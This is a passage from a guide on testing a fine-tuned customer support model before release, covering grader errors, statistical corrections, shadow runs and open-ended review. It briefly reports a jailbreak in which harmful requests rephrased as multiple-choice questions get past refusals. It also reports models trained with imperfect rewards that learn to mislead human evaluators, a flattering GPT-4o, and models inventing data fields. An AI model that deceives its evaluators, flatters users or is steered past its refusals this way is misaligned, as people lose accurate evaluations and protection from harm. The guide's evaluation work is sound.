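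When harm is rare, people can instead read every reply the grader flags. If the company grades 10,000 replies from each version, they would read about 390 from the incumbent and 470 from a candidate with a 2% harm rate. Removing the false alarms leaves about 90 harmful replies from the incumbent and 180 from the candidate, so the doubling is obvious. This still assumes that the grader catches the same share of harmful replies from both versions, and the reviewers don't see the ones it missed.

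### Safety graders and fine-tuned models

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a grader's errors can change a great deal after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four small models on each of five harmless datasets, one of general instructions and four with checkable answers. They used four adapter settings and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, for a total of 400 checkpoints.

They tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks. Their main grader was Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that flags harmful content. For the models trained on general instructions, they also used the SORRY-Bench benchmark's own grader, which decides whether a reply complies with the request.

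The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard flagged. For each dataset with checkable answers, the results come from the checkpoint most accurate on the training task, which is the one a developer would probably choose.

| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
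| Science with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| True or false | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Qwen3-8B appeared five times as harmful after training on multiple-choice questions, while its accuracy on those questions rose from 86% to 91%. The increase in harmfulness probably comes from the meaningless one-letter and one-word replies described earlier, which Llama Guard often marked as unsafe. For example, a Llama model trained on true-or-false questions answered "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder. Llama Guard marked that reply as unsafe, probably because its own training included few such exchanges.

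Vishnubhotla and colleagues think "safe" is the better label for such replies. That removes the false alarm, but a model that answers every dangerous request with "B" would then get an excellent safety score. The support company would do better to count incoherent replies as a separate kind of failure before grading safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. In the smaller Qwen model, the flagged share rose with perplexity. But a fluent reply about the wrong subject has low perplexity, so someone should also check whether replies address the request. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also cite another study, which found that rewriting harmful requests as multiple-choice questions could get past refusals, so a model that now answers in letters needs safety prompts in that format too.

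The conclusions also depended on the choice of prompts and grader. After training on school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was clearly safer than the original on SORRY-Bench's prompts but less safe on another of the four prompt sets. For the smallest Llama, the share of harmful replies often fell between the first and last epochs, while the share of requests it complied with rose.

Changes in style much milder than incoherence can also affect a safety grader. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, without changing their meaning. People labeled the rewritten replies almost the same as the originals. When the replies read like stories, the share of harmful ones missed rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench grader and from 2% to 12% for another grader, WildGuard. Llama Guard's misses barely changed,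 but its false alarms rose from 12% to 18%. There were only 50 harmful replies, so WildGuard's increase amounts to five replies, while HarmBench's amounts to 12 and is harder to dismiss. Bullet points slightly improved every grader's accuracy, so a candidate that only learned to use lists could get a different safety score.

Apologies could have a similar effect, because models often apologise when they refuse. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested apologies and other features common in safe replies, such as citations and offers to help with something else, and concluded that model graders are not robust to them. A support assistant trained on human agents' chats will probably apologise often, even in replies that go on to do something harmful.

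Fraser and colleagues studied 150 checkpoints of two models and found that seemingly minor settings also affect safety scores after fine-tuning. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B complied with either 73% or 82% of harmful requests after the same training, depending only on the random seed. Results from repeated tests of a single model also varied more after fine-tuning than before. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average compliance in the Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral. The Llama result is another reason to test both versions at the temperature used in service.

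Fraser and colleagues also give an example of compliant replies that differ widely in harm. They asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use against a relative with different political views. Mistral wrote a string of abuse, which a separate tool rated 0.90 for toxicity, while Llama wrote a vague remark about the economy, rated 0.04. The grader counted both as compliance. If the support company's candidate complies more often than the incumbent, someone needs to check how harmful the extra compliant replies are.

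### When the correction fails

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the estimated rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how severe these errors can be when J also differs between the two models.

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers, so the true difference could be measured. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large graded the answers. The shared correction uses one set of error rates for both models. The method in the last row, explained below, uses human labels of each model's own answers.

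| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw grader scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Shared correction | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Separate labels for each model, PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a real lead into a large deficit whose 95% interval excluded zero. The difference in J between Gemma's answers (only 0.09) and Qwen's (0.38) was a warning. In mathematics, J was moderate for both models, and the difference could have been due to chance. The shared correction still produced a clear deficit, although the two models were almost equally good.

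The mathematics result is more worrying for release decisions because an incumbent and a candidate are usually close to equal. But they usually come from the same original model and write more alike than Gemma and Qwen do, so a grader's error rates probably differ less between them. The company can check this by estimating J separately for each version. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, but the lack of one doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. The correction can also fail if error rates vary by type of request and the human labels come from a different mix of requests.

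### Length, position and self-preference

Graders often compare two replies and choose the better one, which makes them sensitive to features unrelated to quality. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model graders for position bias, a preference for whichever reply comes first or second. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none, while Qwen 3 8B's choices were 19 percentage points off an even split. If a company always showed Qwen 3 8B the incumbent's reply in the same position, one of two equally good versions could appear to win 69% of the comparisons. Repeating the test would not reveal the bias, because Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were very consistent.

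The usual remedy is to grade each pair twice with the order swapped and count a win only if both verdicts agree. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that order-swapping reduced accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points for three of its graders on a difficult benchmark designed to mislead them. The support company could test grading with and without the swap on pairs that people have already compared. It should also hide which version wrote which reply, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels naming the author bias model graders in both directions.

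Recent studies appear to disagree about whether graders favor longer replies. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between graders' verdicts and the difference in length between two replies. *Judging the Judges* tested pairs in which one reply was padded with filler. Three graders preferred the longer version, Claude mildly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. The filler test is the better guide for a fine-tuned model because it changes length but not useful content. Human support agents tend to write briefly, so a candidate trained on their chats may lose points with one grader and gain them with another. The company can check how length affects its own grader by padding some of the incumbent's replies and grading them again.

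Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that this preference can extend to models from the same family, and notes that some of it may be deserved, because a strong model's replies may be better. When both versions come from the same family, much of this bias should cancel out. It would return if the company trained the candidate on the grader's own replies, because the candidate would then imitate the grader. In that case, the company should use a grader from another family.

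Adding more graders has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of them share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one grader made 84 errors with high confidence. Three language-model graders made the same error in 218 of their 252 verdicts on those items, compared with about 121 expected.

### Checking a grader against people

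To measure a model grader's errors, the company can draw test items at random and have people grade both versions' replies without knowing which version wrote each one. Two people should grade each reply independently and settle their disagreements before anyone sees the model grader's grade. The company then calculates sensitivity and specificity separately for the incumbent and the candidate. Labeling only the incumbent's replies would miss the problem in the last row of the first table.

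Raw agreement is a poor summary of the result. If 1% of replies are harmful, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so a grader that agrees with people no more often than chance scores zero. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85% of the time on a popular benchmark but had a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 85% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. They also found that a grader's ranking didn't transfer well between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on one and twentieth on another. The company therefore needs to test graders on its own customers' conversations.

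A grader's high average accuracy can also hide errors on difficult items. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), graders with a basic prompt were about 98% accurate on items where people nearly agreed and 62% accurate on ambiguous ones. Of the 406 errors, 359 were on ambiguous items. Regressions may well be concentrated there too, since a slightly weaker model will fail borderline cases first. If people can't agree on whether a reply is acceptable, the company should rewrite the standard before looking for a better grader.

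### Combining a few human grades with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference, the method behind the last row of Fiedler's results, uses human grades to correct the average of many automatic ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies it to AI evaluation. In its simplest form:

corrected score = grader's average on all replies + average of (human grade − grader's grade) on the labelled replies

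Suppose people grade both versions' replies to 200 of the company's 1,000 items, chosen at random. On the incumbent's replies, people and the grader both pass 160, so its score stays at 80.0%. On the candidate's, people pass 161 but the grader passes only 156. The grader therefore scored the candidate 2.5 points too low, and correcting for this raises the candidate's score from 78.5% to 81.0%, turning an apparent loss of 1.5 points into a gain of one point.

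That reversal depends on very few replies. If the grader wrongly failed eight of the candidate's 200 replies and wrongly passed three, the 95% interval for the 2.5-point correction runs from about −0.7 to +5.7 points. The company has reason to suspect its grader, but it needs more human labels to tell whether the candidate is better or worse.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the automatic grades less weight when they agree poorly with people. With a very large number of automatic grades, a set of human labels becomes as informative as a larger set:

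effective labels = actual labels / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. If both pass 80% of replies, 200 human labels are worth about 690 at 95% agreement, but only about 280 at 85%. Even a strong model may not reach those levels on matters of taste. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If the two choices were equally common, 200 labels would be worth about 230 at 68% agreement, so automatic grading would add little.

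Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the Rogan–Gladen correction. None of the seven graders they tested on chatbot comparisons did better than using the same number of human labels to grade replies directly, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. They still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it stays accurate as long as the grader's error rates are the same, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labelled replies have a different pass rate from the ones under test. Prediction-powered inference is probably the better choice for a company that can draw a fresh random sample from each version. The Rogan–Gladen correction suits a company that has to reuse last year's labels, provided the candidate's style hasn't changed the grader's error rates.

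Human review is especially useful for the items that flipped. In the earlier case of 45 losses and 30 gains, people could read all 75 pairs of replies in a day or two. If they confirmed only 25 of the losses and 24 of the gains, the apparent regression would shrink from a net loss of 15 items to 1. They should also read a random sample of the other 925 items, where the grader may have passed both replies although one was bad.

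### Replacing the grader

A new version of a grader can change scores even when the models being graded haven't changed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. One Qwen update made the grader more lenient. After an update to Mistral Small, the grader gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific reasons for each one. The same Mistral version could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

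Zhang and Yang propose testing a new grader with about 200 calls on items of known quality. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the team should not use it. If it ranks the items differently, the team has to regrade its earlier results. If it only shifts every score by the same amount, the team can correct the scores by calculation. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the exact thresholds need more testing than the general procedure.

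Like the other test settings, the grader's model version and prompt should stay the same throughout the comparison. If the support company has to replace the grader, it needs to regrade the incumbent's saved replies as well as the candidate's. Otherwise, a stricter grader could give the candidate 77% where the old one gave the incumbent 80%, even if the candidate is no worse. Regrading 1,000 saved replies takes little work because the incumbent doesn't have to generate new ones.

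A company that uses a grader through an outside provider may not know when the model changes. To find out, it can regularly regrade a fixed set of replies that people have already labelled. Because the replies stay the same, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a statistical version of this check. The method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs, and it correctly identified the source of the shift caused by a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new result, raised false alarms in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

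*PromptOps* (2026) points out that even a frozen grader's agreement with people can fall simply because the cases it sees have changed. A grader calibrated before the company launched a subscription plan may handle questions about that plan badly, and the old labelled replies wouldn't reveal this. The company needs people to label some fresh replies for each candidate, including replies on new subjects.

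### When the score is a poor stand-in for what users need

A grader can agree perfectly with people and still measure the wrong thing. Fraser and colleagues note that a model which refuses every request would get a perfect score on any safety benchmark. Similarly, a customer support assistant could answer every question politely and send the customer to a help page. It would pass a standard that requires only a courteous and accurate reply, but customers would still have to solve the problem themselves.

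Models can learn to exploit human graders' weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) concluded that models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong. Rewarding only correct answers instead improved correctness, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. If the support company trains the candidate on customers' ratings, its human labels may therefore be less accurate for the candidate than for the incumbent, and no correction based on those labels would remove the error. Ratings from live users can mislead in the same way, as OpenAI found with a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

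The best way to keep graders from being swayed by confident wording is to give them facts to check the reply against. A person who grades a reply about a late parcel should see the order record and the current refund policy. A program can check whether the delivery date in the reply matches the database. These checks cover only part of what makes a reply good.

The company can also check its grading standard against customer outcomes. It could grade 500 of the incumbent's past conversations and see whether customers who got "acceptable" replies came back with the same problem less often than customers who got unacceptable ones. If they came back just as often, a higher score on that standard would be little reason to release a model. The company can't run this check on the candidate yet, because no customer has received its replies.

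## Setting up a shadow run on real traffic

Support teams used shadow runs before chat models became common. *Shadow mode deployments* (2020) describes classifiers that decided when to send a customer an automatic answer. The engineers held the answers back and checked a sample of the decisions by hand. Within days they knew the classifiers' precision (the share of withheld answers that were right) and recall (the share of suitable questions the classifiers would have answered). They could then switch the classifiers on or retrain them.

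Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers working on applications such as advertising, banking and self-driving cars. Ten described releasing models in stages. One engineer used shadow mode to estimate the effect of new features, another to reject ideas that would have failed later, and a third to persuade product managers that a model was worth releasing. The third engineer also caught a chatbot's failures by giving it very small shares of live traffic. Shankar and colleagues conclude that shadow mode can't evaluate products with a feedback loop, such as recommender systems, because users never react to the hidden output. The same limit applies to support conversations.

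### Live mirroring and replay

In live mirroring, the team copies requests to the candidate as customers send them. Each request contains the system prompt, the conversation so far and the customer's latest message. *Shadow Traffic for AI Systems*, a practitioner's guide, describes roughly this sequence:

1. The gateway, the software that all requests pass through, sends the request to the incumbent as usual and keeps a copy.
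2. The incumbent replies to the customer.
3. The candidate answers the copy, and the system stores its reply without sending it to anyone.
4. The log keeps the request and both replies together, with each version's response time and cost, and details such as the customer's language.

Replay uses conversations that have already happened. Williams and colleagues do it as follows:

1. They draw customer messages at random from recent conversations.
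2. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
3. The candidate writes the next reply under conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
4. They search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then use fixed graders to measure how often each known kind occurs.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic to check the estimates.

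| | Live mirroring | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Includes questions about this morning's outage | Uses conversations that are days or weeks old |
| Cost | Doubles the cost of generating replies if the team copies all traffic | Covers only the chosen messages, but the team has to rebuild the original conditions |
| Response time | Shows speed and failures under live conditions | Shows only the speed of the test system |
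| Repeatability | The next candidate gets different requests | Every version can answer the same requests |
| Privacy | The candidate usually processes messages before anyone can remove personal details | The team needs stored conversations, but can filter and de-identify them first |

If the support company's customers send four messages per conversation on average, the incumbent writes 200,000 replies a day. Copying 5% of requests gives 10,000 candidate replies a day at a twentieth of the cost of copying everything. But if the company gives the candidate as many servers as the incumbent has, those servers will be nearly idle and the candidate will seem faster than it would be in service. To measure speed fairly, the company should give the candidate about 5% of the incumbent's capacity.

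Replay is better for finding regressions in the replies, because the company can fix a candidate and run it again on the same messages. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the infrastructure only has to be built once, after which the team can reuse conversations and graders. Live mirroring is better for finding faults in the serving system. AWS offers it for testing a new model, new serving software or a new type of machine. The company could do most of its testing by replay, then mirror a few days of traffic to check speed and configuration. It could also save the mirrored requests for later replays, if its privacy rules allow.

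### Choosing the requests

The simplest method is uniform sampling, which gives every customer message the same chance of selection. The share of bad replies in the sample then estimates the share among all replies. Long conversations contribute more messages, so this share can differ from the average across conversations. Suppose half of the company's conversations have two customer messages and half have six. Three quarters of a uniform sample will come from the long ones. If the candidate's replies are bad 1% of the time in short conversations and 3% of the time in long ones, the sample will show a rate of 2.5%. Choosing a conversation first and then one message from it would give 2%. The company can use either method but has to use the same one for both versions.

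The sample also has to be large enough to contain the faults that matter. To have a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a fault, the team needs a number of replies equal to about three divided by the fault's rate. If the fault occurs in one reply in 10,000, that is about 30,000 replies. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

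Stratified sampling divides traffic into groups and takes more from the rare or risky ones. If cancellations make up 2% of messages, a uniform sample of 2,000 will contain only about 40. The company could instead take 1,000 cancellations and 1,000 other messages. To estimate the rate in ordinary traffic, it then weights each reply:

weight = group's share of traffic / group's share of the sample

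| Group | Share of traffic | Share of sample | Weight | Bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 80 of 1,000 |
| Everything else | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 20 of 1,000 |

Without weights, the rate of bad replies would appear to be 5%. The weighted rate is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 1.96) / 2,000, or about 2.1%. Sampling more cancellations cuts the standard error for that group from about 4.3 points to 0.9, but it raises the standard error of the overall rate from about 0.32 points to 0.43 because the sample contains fewer ordinary messages.

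Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling to look for failures too rare to appear in a uniform sample. OpenAI has since announced LASER, a tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations useful for safety testing. A team that selects messages with such a tool can estimate how often failures occur in ordinary traffic only if every message had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Taking only the messages a classifier ranks highest doesn't meet this condition, so the resulting set, like a set of hard prompts, can't be used to estimate that rate.

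Recent conversations are more useful than old ones because traffic changes over time. In Williams and colleagues' data, rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models. They sampled from long periods and later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. This evidence is suggestive at best, because OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those periods. The support company could use the last two full weeks, which would cover each day of the week equally. If it plans to release the candidate just before Christmas, it could add a separate group of messages from the previous December.

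As with the test suite, the replayed conversations should not overlap with the candidate's training data. Using only conversations that started after the company collected that data avoids most of the overlap.

### Matching the incumbent's conditions

As in offline tests, both versions need the same settings, including the tool descriptions. A replay also needs the original date in the prompt. If a customer wrote on Tuesday that a parcel was due "yesterday" and it gives Friday's date, the candidate will misjudge how late the parcel is.

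Retrieved documents are harder to match. Suppose the assistant looks up the refund policy before answering, and the company shortened the refund period on Wednesday. If the candidate answers Tuesday's message using the new policy, its reply will contradict the earlier messages in the conversation. The company can avoid this by saving the documents that the incumbent retrieved. But a candidate that words its search differently might have found other documents on Tuesday, so the company also needs dated copies of the whole collection.

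Some conversations may be impossible to replay. Williams and colleagues left out those with file attachments because their pipeline couldn't process them. If many of the support company's customers send photos of damaged goods, excluding those conversations would leave a large gap in the test.

Less visible differences in the pipeline matter too. Williams and colleagues generated their replies with different software from the live service, and they suspect this caused most of the error that came from their test environment. Running the incumbent on the same requests through the shadow pipeline, as a control, can reveal such a problem. Suppose 2% of the incumbent's original replies were bad, but 4% are bad when it answers the same messages in replay. If 4% of the candidate's replayed replies are also bad, the pipeline is the likely cause of the increase, and there is no sign of a regression.

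The shadow run must not slow the service for customers. If the incumbent and the candidate are two adapters, they could share one server, but they would compete for its processor. Separate servers avoid this, although the candidate's lookups still add to the load on the order database. When the candidate falls behind, the system should drop copied requests without affecting the incumbent's. The team should record how many requests the system drops and when, because most will come from the busiest hours, when customers may be writing about an outage.

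### Histories written by the incumbent

In both forms of shadow run, the candidate responds to a conversation that the incumbent has shaped, which can hide a fault. Suppose the candidate has stopped checking a customer's identity before discussing an account. The incumbent normally checks in its first reply, so by the customer's third message the check is already in the history and the candidate's next reply looks fine. Only a test on the first message would reveal the missing check. The company should score replies separately by their position in the conversation.

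An incumbent's mistake can also make the candidate look worse, because if the incumbent got the problem wrong two messages earlier, the candidate has to recover from an error it might never have made. The style of the earlier replies probably affects the candidate too, since language models tend to continue the patterns in their input. A candidate that would normally write long replies may write short ones after several short replies from the incumbent, so a shadow run may understate how much the model has drifted.

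A team can test whole conversations by having a language model play the customer. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Nubank's simulated customers respond to the agent's actual replies. Each conversation ends when the customer's goal is met or clearly out of reach, or when the conversation reaches a set limit. The delivery company DoorDash turns each past support transcript into one scenario, which supplies the customer's story and the order data, so an engineer can trace every simulated failure back to a real case. DoorDash also reports that automating the full regression test for its shopping assistant cut the time from more than six hours to about 20 minutes, which was fast enough to test a change of the underlying model.

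A team can also combine real and simulated messages. If the candidate's reply means the same as the incumbent's, the replay can continue with the customer's real next message because it still fits. A simulated customer takes over only when the two replies differ in meaning. This uses as much real text as possible, but the candidate's most unusual replies, which are often the ones that matter most, still get simulated reactions.

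### Tools that change things

A shadow copy must not send emails, spend money or change records. Otherwise, if a customer asks for a refund and both versions can issue one, the customer will be refunded twice. The company should enforce this through access permissions, because a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt.

**Blocked writes** are the simplest protection. The candidate can read data, but the system intercepts any attempt to change it. The team must then decide what result the candidate gets. An error message creates a failure that would not have happened in service, and Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. A false report of success causes trouble if the candidate later checks the order and finds no refund. Some lookups also have side effects. An identity check may text a code to the customer, and a web search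 could send a customer's name to an outside company.

Live mirroring adds a timing problem. If the incumbent has already issued the refund, the candidate will find it on the order and may correctly not issue another. The log would then contain a difference between the two versions that arose only because the incumbent ran first.

**Recorded responses** avoid this by giving the candidate the results that the incumbent received, but they work only if the candidate makes the same calls. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on testing interdependent software services, describes a standard method that returns the response to the most similar recorded request. A more refined version copies details from the new request into that response. In customer support, a near match can be worse than none, because the order with the most similar number belongs to somebody else. The company could accept only exact matches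 and count the calls without one. Discarding the conversations that contain unmatched calls would bias the test, because those are the ones in which the candidate behaved differently.

**Containers** are isolated environments with their own copy of the software and files. For OpenAI's coding agents, Williams and colleagues restored the code as it was at the time of each conversation and ran the commands that didn't need a network. The support company could do the same with a copy of its order database. The candidate could then issue a refund, see it on the order and continue. The company would delete the copy afterwards. But the container can't reproduce outside services such as the courier's tracking system, and every copy contains customers' data.

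**Simulated tools** use another language model to write the results. They can respond to any call, including one the incumbent never made, but the results may be wrong. To make the results more realistic, Williams and colleagues gave the simulator the original conversation, the restored code, a database of past calls and results, and read-only access to network services. The original conversation helps less when the candidate takes a very different path. Results must also stay consistent within a conversation. In *Screen Before You Serve*, a record must not change between two lookups unless the agent has changed it. Nubank can leave read-only tools, such as knowledge base search, connected to the real systems, so it has fewer results to simulate.

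The support company will probably need a mixture, such as recorded responses for exact matches, a dated copy of the database for other lookups, and simulated results for refunds and emails. The team should log which method produced each result so that it can check whether the candidate's failures cluster around one of them. It should also log every attempted action, because trying to refund $400 on a $40 order is a serious fault even if no money moves.

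### Consent, de-identification and access

A shadow run uses customers' messages for a purpose they may not expect. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats and business accounts. Software removed account identifiers and other identifying information before the tests, and the published results contain only totals and comparisons. The support company should check that its own terms cover this kind of testing, and it should exclude customers who have opted out. The results will then describe only the remaining customers, who may differ from those excluded. For example, people with sensitive problems may be more likely to opt out.

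Crude de-identification can damage the test. Blanking out an order number makes the order impossible to look up, and the model may treat a message full of blanks as a test. It works better to replace real names and numbers with invented ones, using the same replacements in the conversation and the order record. Even then, a customer who mentions being the only pharmacist in a small town may remain identifiable, so the company should still treat the text as personal data.

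In live mirroring, the candidate usually has to process the original message so that it gets the same input as the production model. The company can limit the privacy risk by running the candidate inside the system that already handles customers' messages and de-identifying the text before storing it. If an outside provider hosts the candidate or the grader, that provider will also receive customers' messages, which the company's existing agreements may not allow.

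Keeping conversations lets the company test every new candidate on the same requests, but it also leaves more data that could leak. The company could delete the text after, say, 60 days and keep only the scores, adding new requests to the replay set as old ones are deleted. When a customer asks for their data to be deleted, the company has to find the copies in the shadow log, the replay set and any cache of graded replies. Few people need access to the text, since reviewers can see just the sample they are grading and most engineers can work with the totals.

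### Teams with little or no traffic

A company with 200 conversations a day, at four replies each, would need more than five weeks to collect 30,000 replies. Replaying all the traffic it has will still reveal common faults, but the company needs other sources to look for rare ones.

Public chat data is one such source. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their de-identified chats. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found the data useful for estimating ordinary chat failures but much less useful for failures that involve tools. The support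 company could use WildChat to look for broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning, but it would learn little about refunds.

Staff can also supply conversations. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding-agent sessions from OpenAI employees to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside the company. The sample was suitable because those employees were the users whose experience they wanted to predict. A support company's staff are less representative of its customers, since they know the products and have no real refund at stake. But they can talk to the candidate directly and react to its replies.

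Simulated customers require no real traffic. Nubank's simulator can start from a description of the agent and its tools, and past conversations are optional. In *Screen Before You Serve*, though, the simulated customers wrote far more than real ones. Customers used 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones, and sent six or more messages in 24% of real conversations, compared with 55% of simulated ones. A candidate that handles patient, detailed explanations could still fail when a customer types "where is it" and leaves after one unhelpful reply. A team without traffic should write some scenarios with very short messages and impatient customers, then replace them with real conversations as soon as it has any.

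## Reading differences on traffic that has no answer key

A shadow run produces pairs of replies to the same customer messages, but no correct answers to judge them against. Most pairs will differ in wording, and a 5% sample yields 10,000 pairs a day, too many for the support company to work out the right answer to every message. The company can still learn a lot, because many faults are recognisable without an ideal reply, and people can use the differences between the two versions to decide which replies to check.

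### Direct checks

With little compute, a program can check whether each reply's tool calls have valid syntax, whether the tools returned errors, whether the reply is in the customer's language, how long it is and whether it refuses the request. The company then compares the results for the two versions. An increase in tool errors is bad whatever the cause. A change in length or refusals is harder to interpret, because a shorter reply may be better and a new refusal may be correct, so someone has to read examples.

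A reply can also pass every format check and be wrong. In *Shadow-testing a fine-tuned 8B against gpt-4o-mini through Bifrost*, Chen describes copying two weeks of live requests to a small fine-tuned model that extracts data from invoices. The fine-tuned model invented fields, such as a tax number that wasn't on the invoice, at a rate of 1.1%, compared with 0.3% for the model already in use. The automatic grader counted these fields as correct because their format was valid. When the team switched to a stricter grader and 2,400 invoices labelled by people, the new model's lead in accuracy shrank from 3.2 points to 1.8. This is one engineer's account, but other teams could easily make the same mistake.

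The support company could catch many invented details by checking whether each amount, date and order number in a reply appears in the conversation, the tool results or the retrieved documents. If one appears in none of them, the model has either calculated it or made it up, and a person can usually tell which.

### Frozen graders for named failures

Detecting some failures requires a model grader but no answer key. The question "Does the reply claim an action that the tool log doesn't show?" has a clear answer even if nobody knows the best reply. The company could write one such question for each failure it worries about, such as revealing another customer's details or promising a refund that the policy rules out.

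Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour this way, using a separate grader prompt for each, and froze the prompts before estimating the rates. Otherwise, a team that rewrites a prompt after seeing the candidate's replies can unintentionally raise or lower the candidate's measured failure rate. The team should also report each rate separately, since a total can hide changes that offset each other.

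The offline corrections for grader error also apply here. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the model's variability rather than the grader, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have. If that also holds for support chats, the company should pay to grade more replies before paying for a more expensive grader.

### Blind pairwise preference

People or a model grader can also read both replies to a message and choose the better one. As in offline grading, reviewers see the order record and the policy but not which version wrote which reply, and the replies appear in random order.

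Suppose reviewers compare 400 pairs of replies. They prefer the incumbent's in 120, the candidate's in 90, and have no preference in 190. If the versions were equally good, the incumbent would win 120 or more of the 210 decided pairs only about 2% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that reviewers like the candidate less, though it doesn't show why.

A preference rate also gives a serious fault the same weight as a clumsy phrase. A candidate could win 60% of comparisons because it is friendlier and still invent a refund rule in 1% of its replies. In 4% of the fine-tuned model's apparent wins in Chen's trial, it had invented a value for a field that the incumbent had correctly left empty. Reviewers should therefore judge separately whether either reply is unacceptable.

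### Open-ended review

Graders with fixed questions find only the failures that somebody thought of. To find others, a team can have a language model describe how the replies in each pair differ, then look for descriptions that recur. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method with these steps:

1. A language model lists the differences between the two replies in each pair.
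2. A program groups similar descriptions.
3. A language model summarises each group in one statement, such as "the new version uses more tables".
4. A grader checks each statement on new pairs.

For the last step, they measured how often the behaviour appears and how often the statement attributes it to the right model:

frequency = pairs where the behaviour appears / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the statement names the right model / pairs where the behaviour appears

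The method used 1,000 real prompts to find differences and another 500 to check them. One test compared a small Qwen model with a copy trained on risky financial advice, and found that the copy gave unethical or dangerous advice. This behaviour appeared in only 17 of the 500 new pairs (3.4%), but it came from the copy every time. The team should therefore rank its findings by severity, because ranking by frequency would have put this one near the bottom. The test also found that the copy's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, which a direct check would have caught with less effort.

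The method found that the newer of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables much more often, a change that Google hadn't documented. A simple count confirmed a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of replies. But the method missed the main change in a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Open-ended review can find only differences that appear in the replies, and that assumption never appeared in the replies to these prompts.

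The choice of prompts matters just as much in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, by Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026). Their method groups related prompts and has a language model describe the difference between the two versions from about 20 pairs of replies per group. A second model then scores new replies against the description, with the version labels hidden. The description is confirmed only if the scores separate the two versions after a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings to about 5%.

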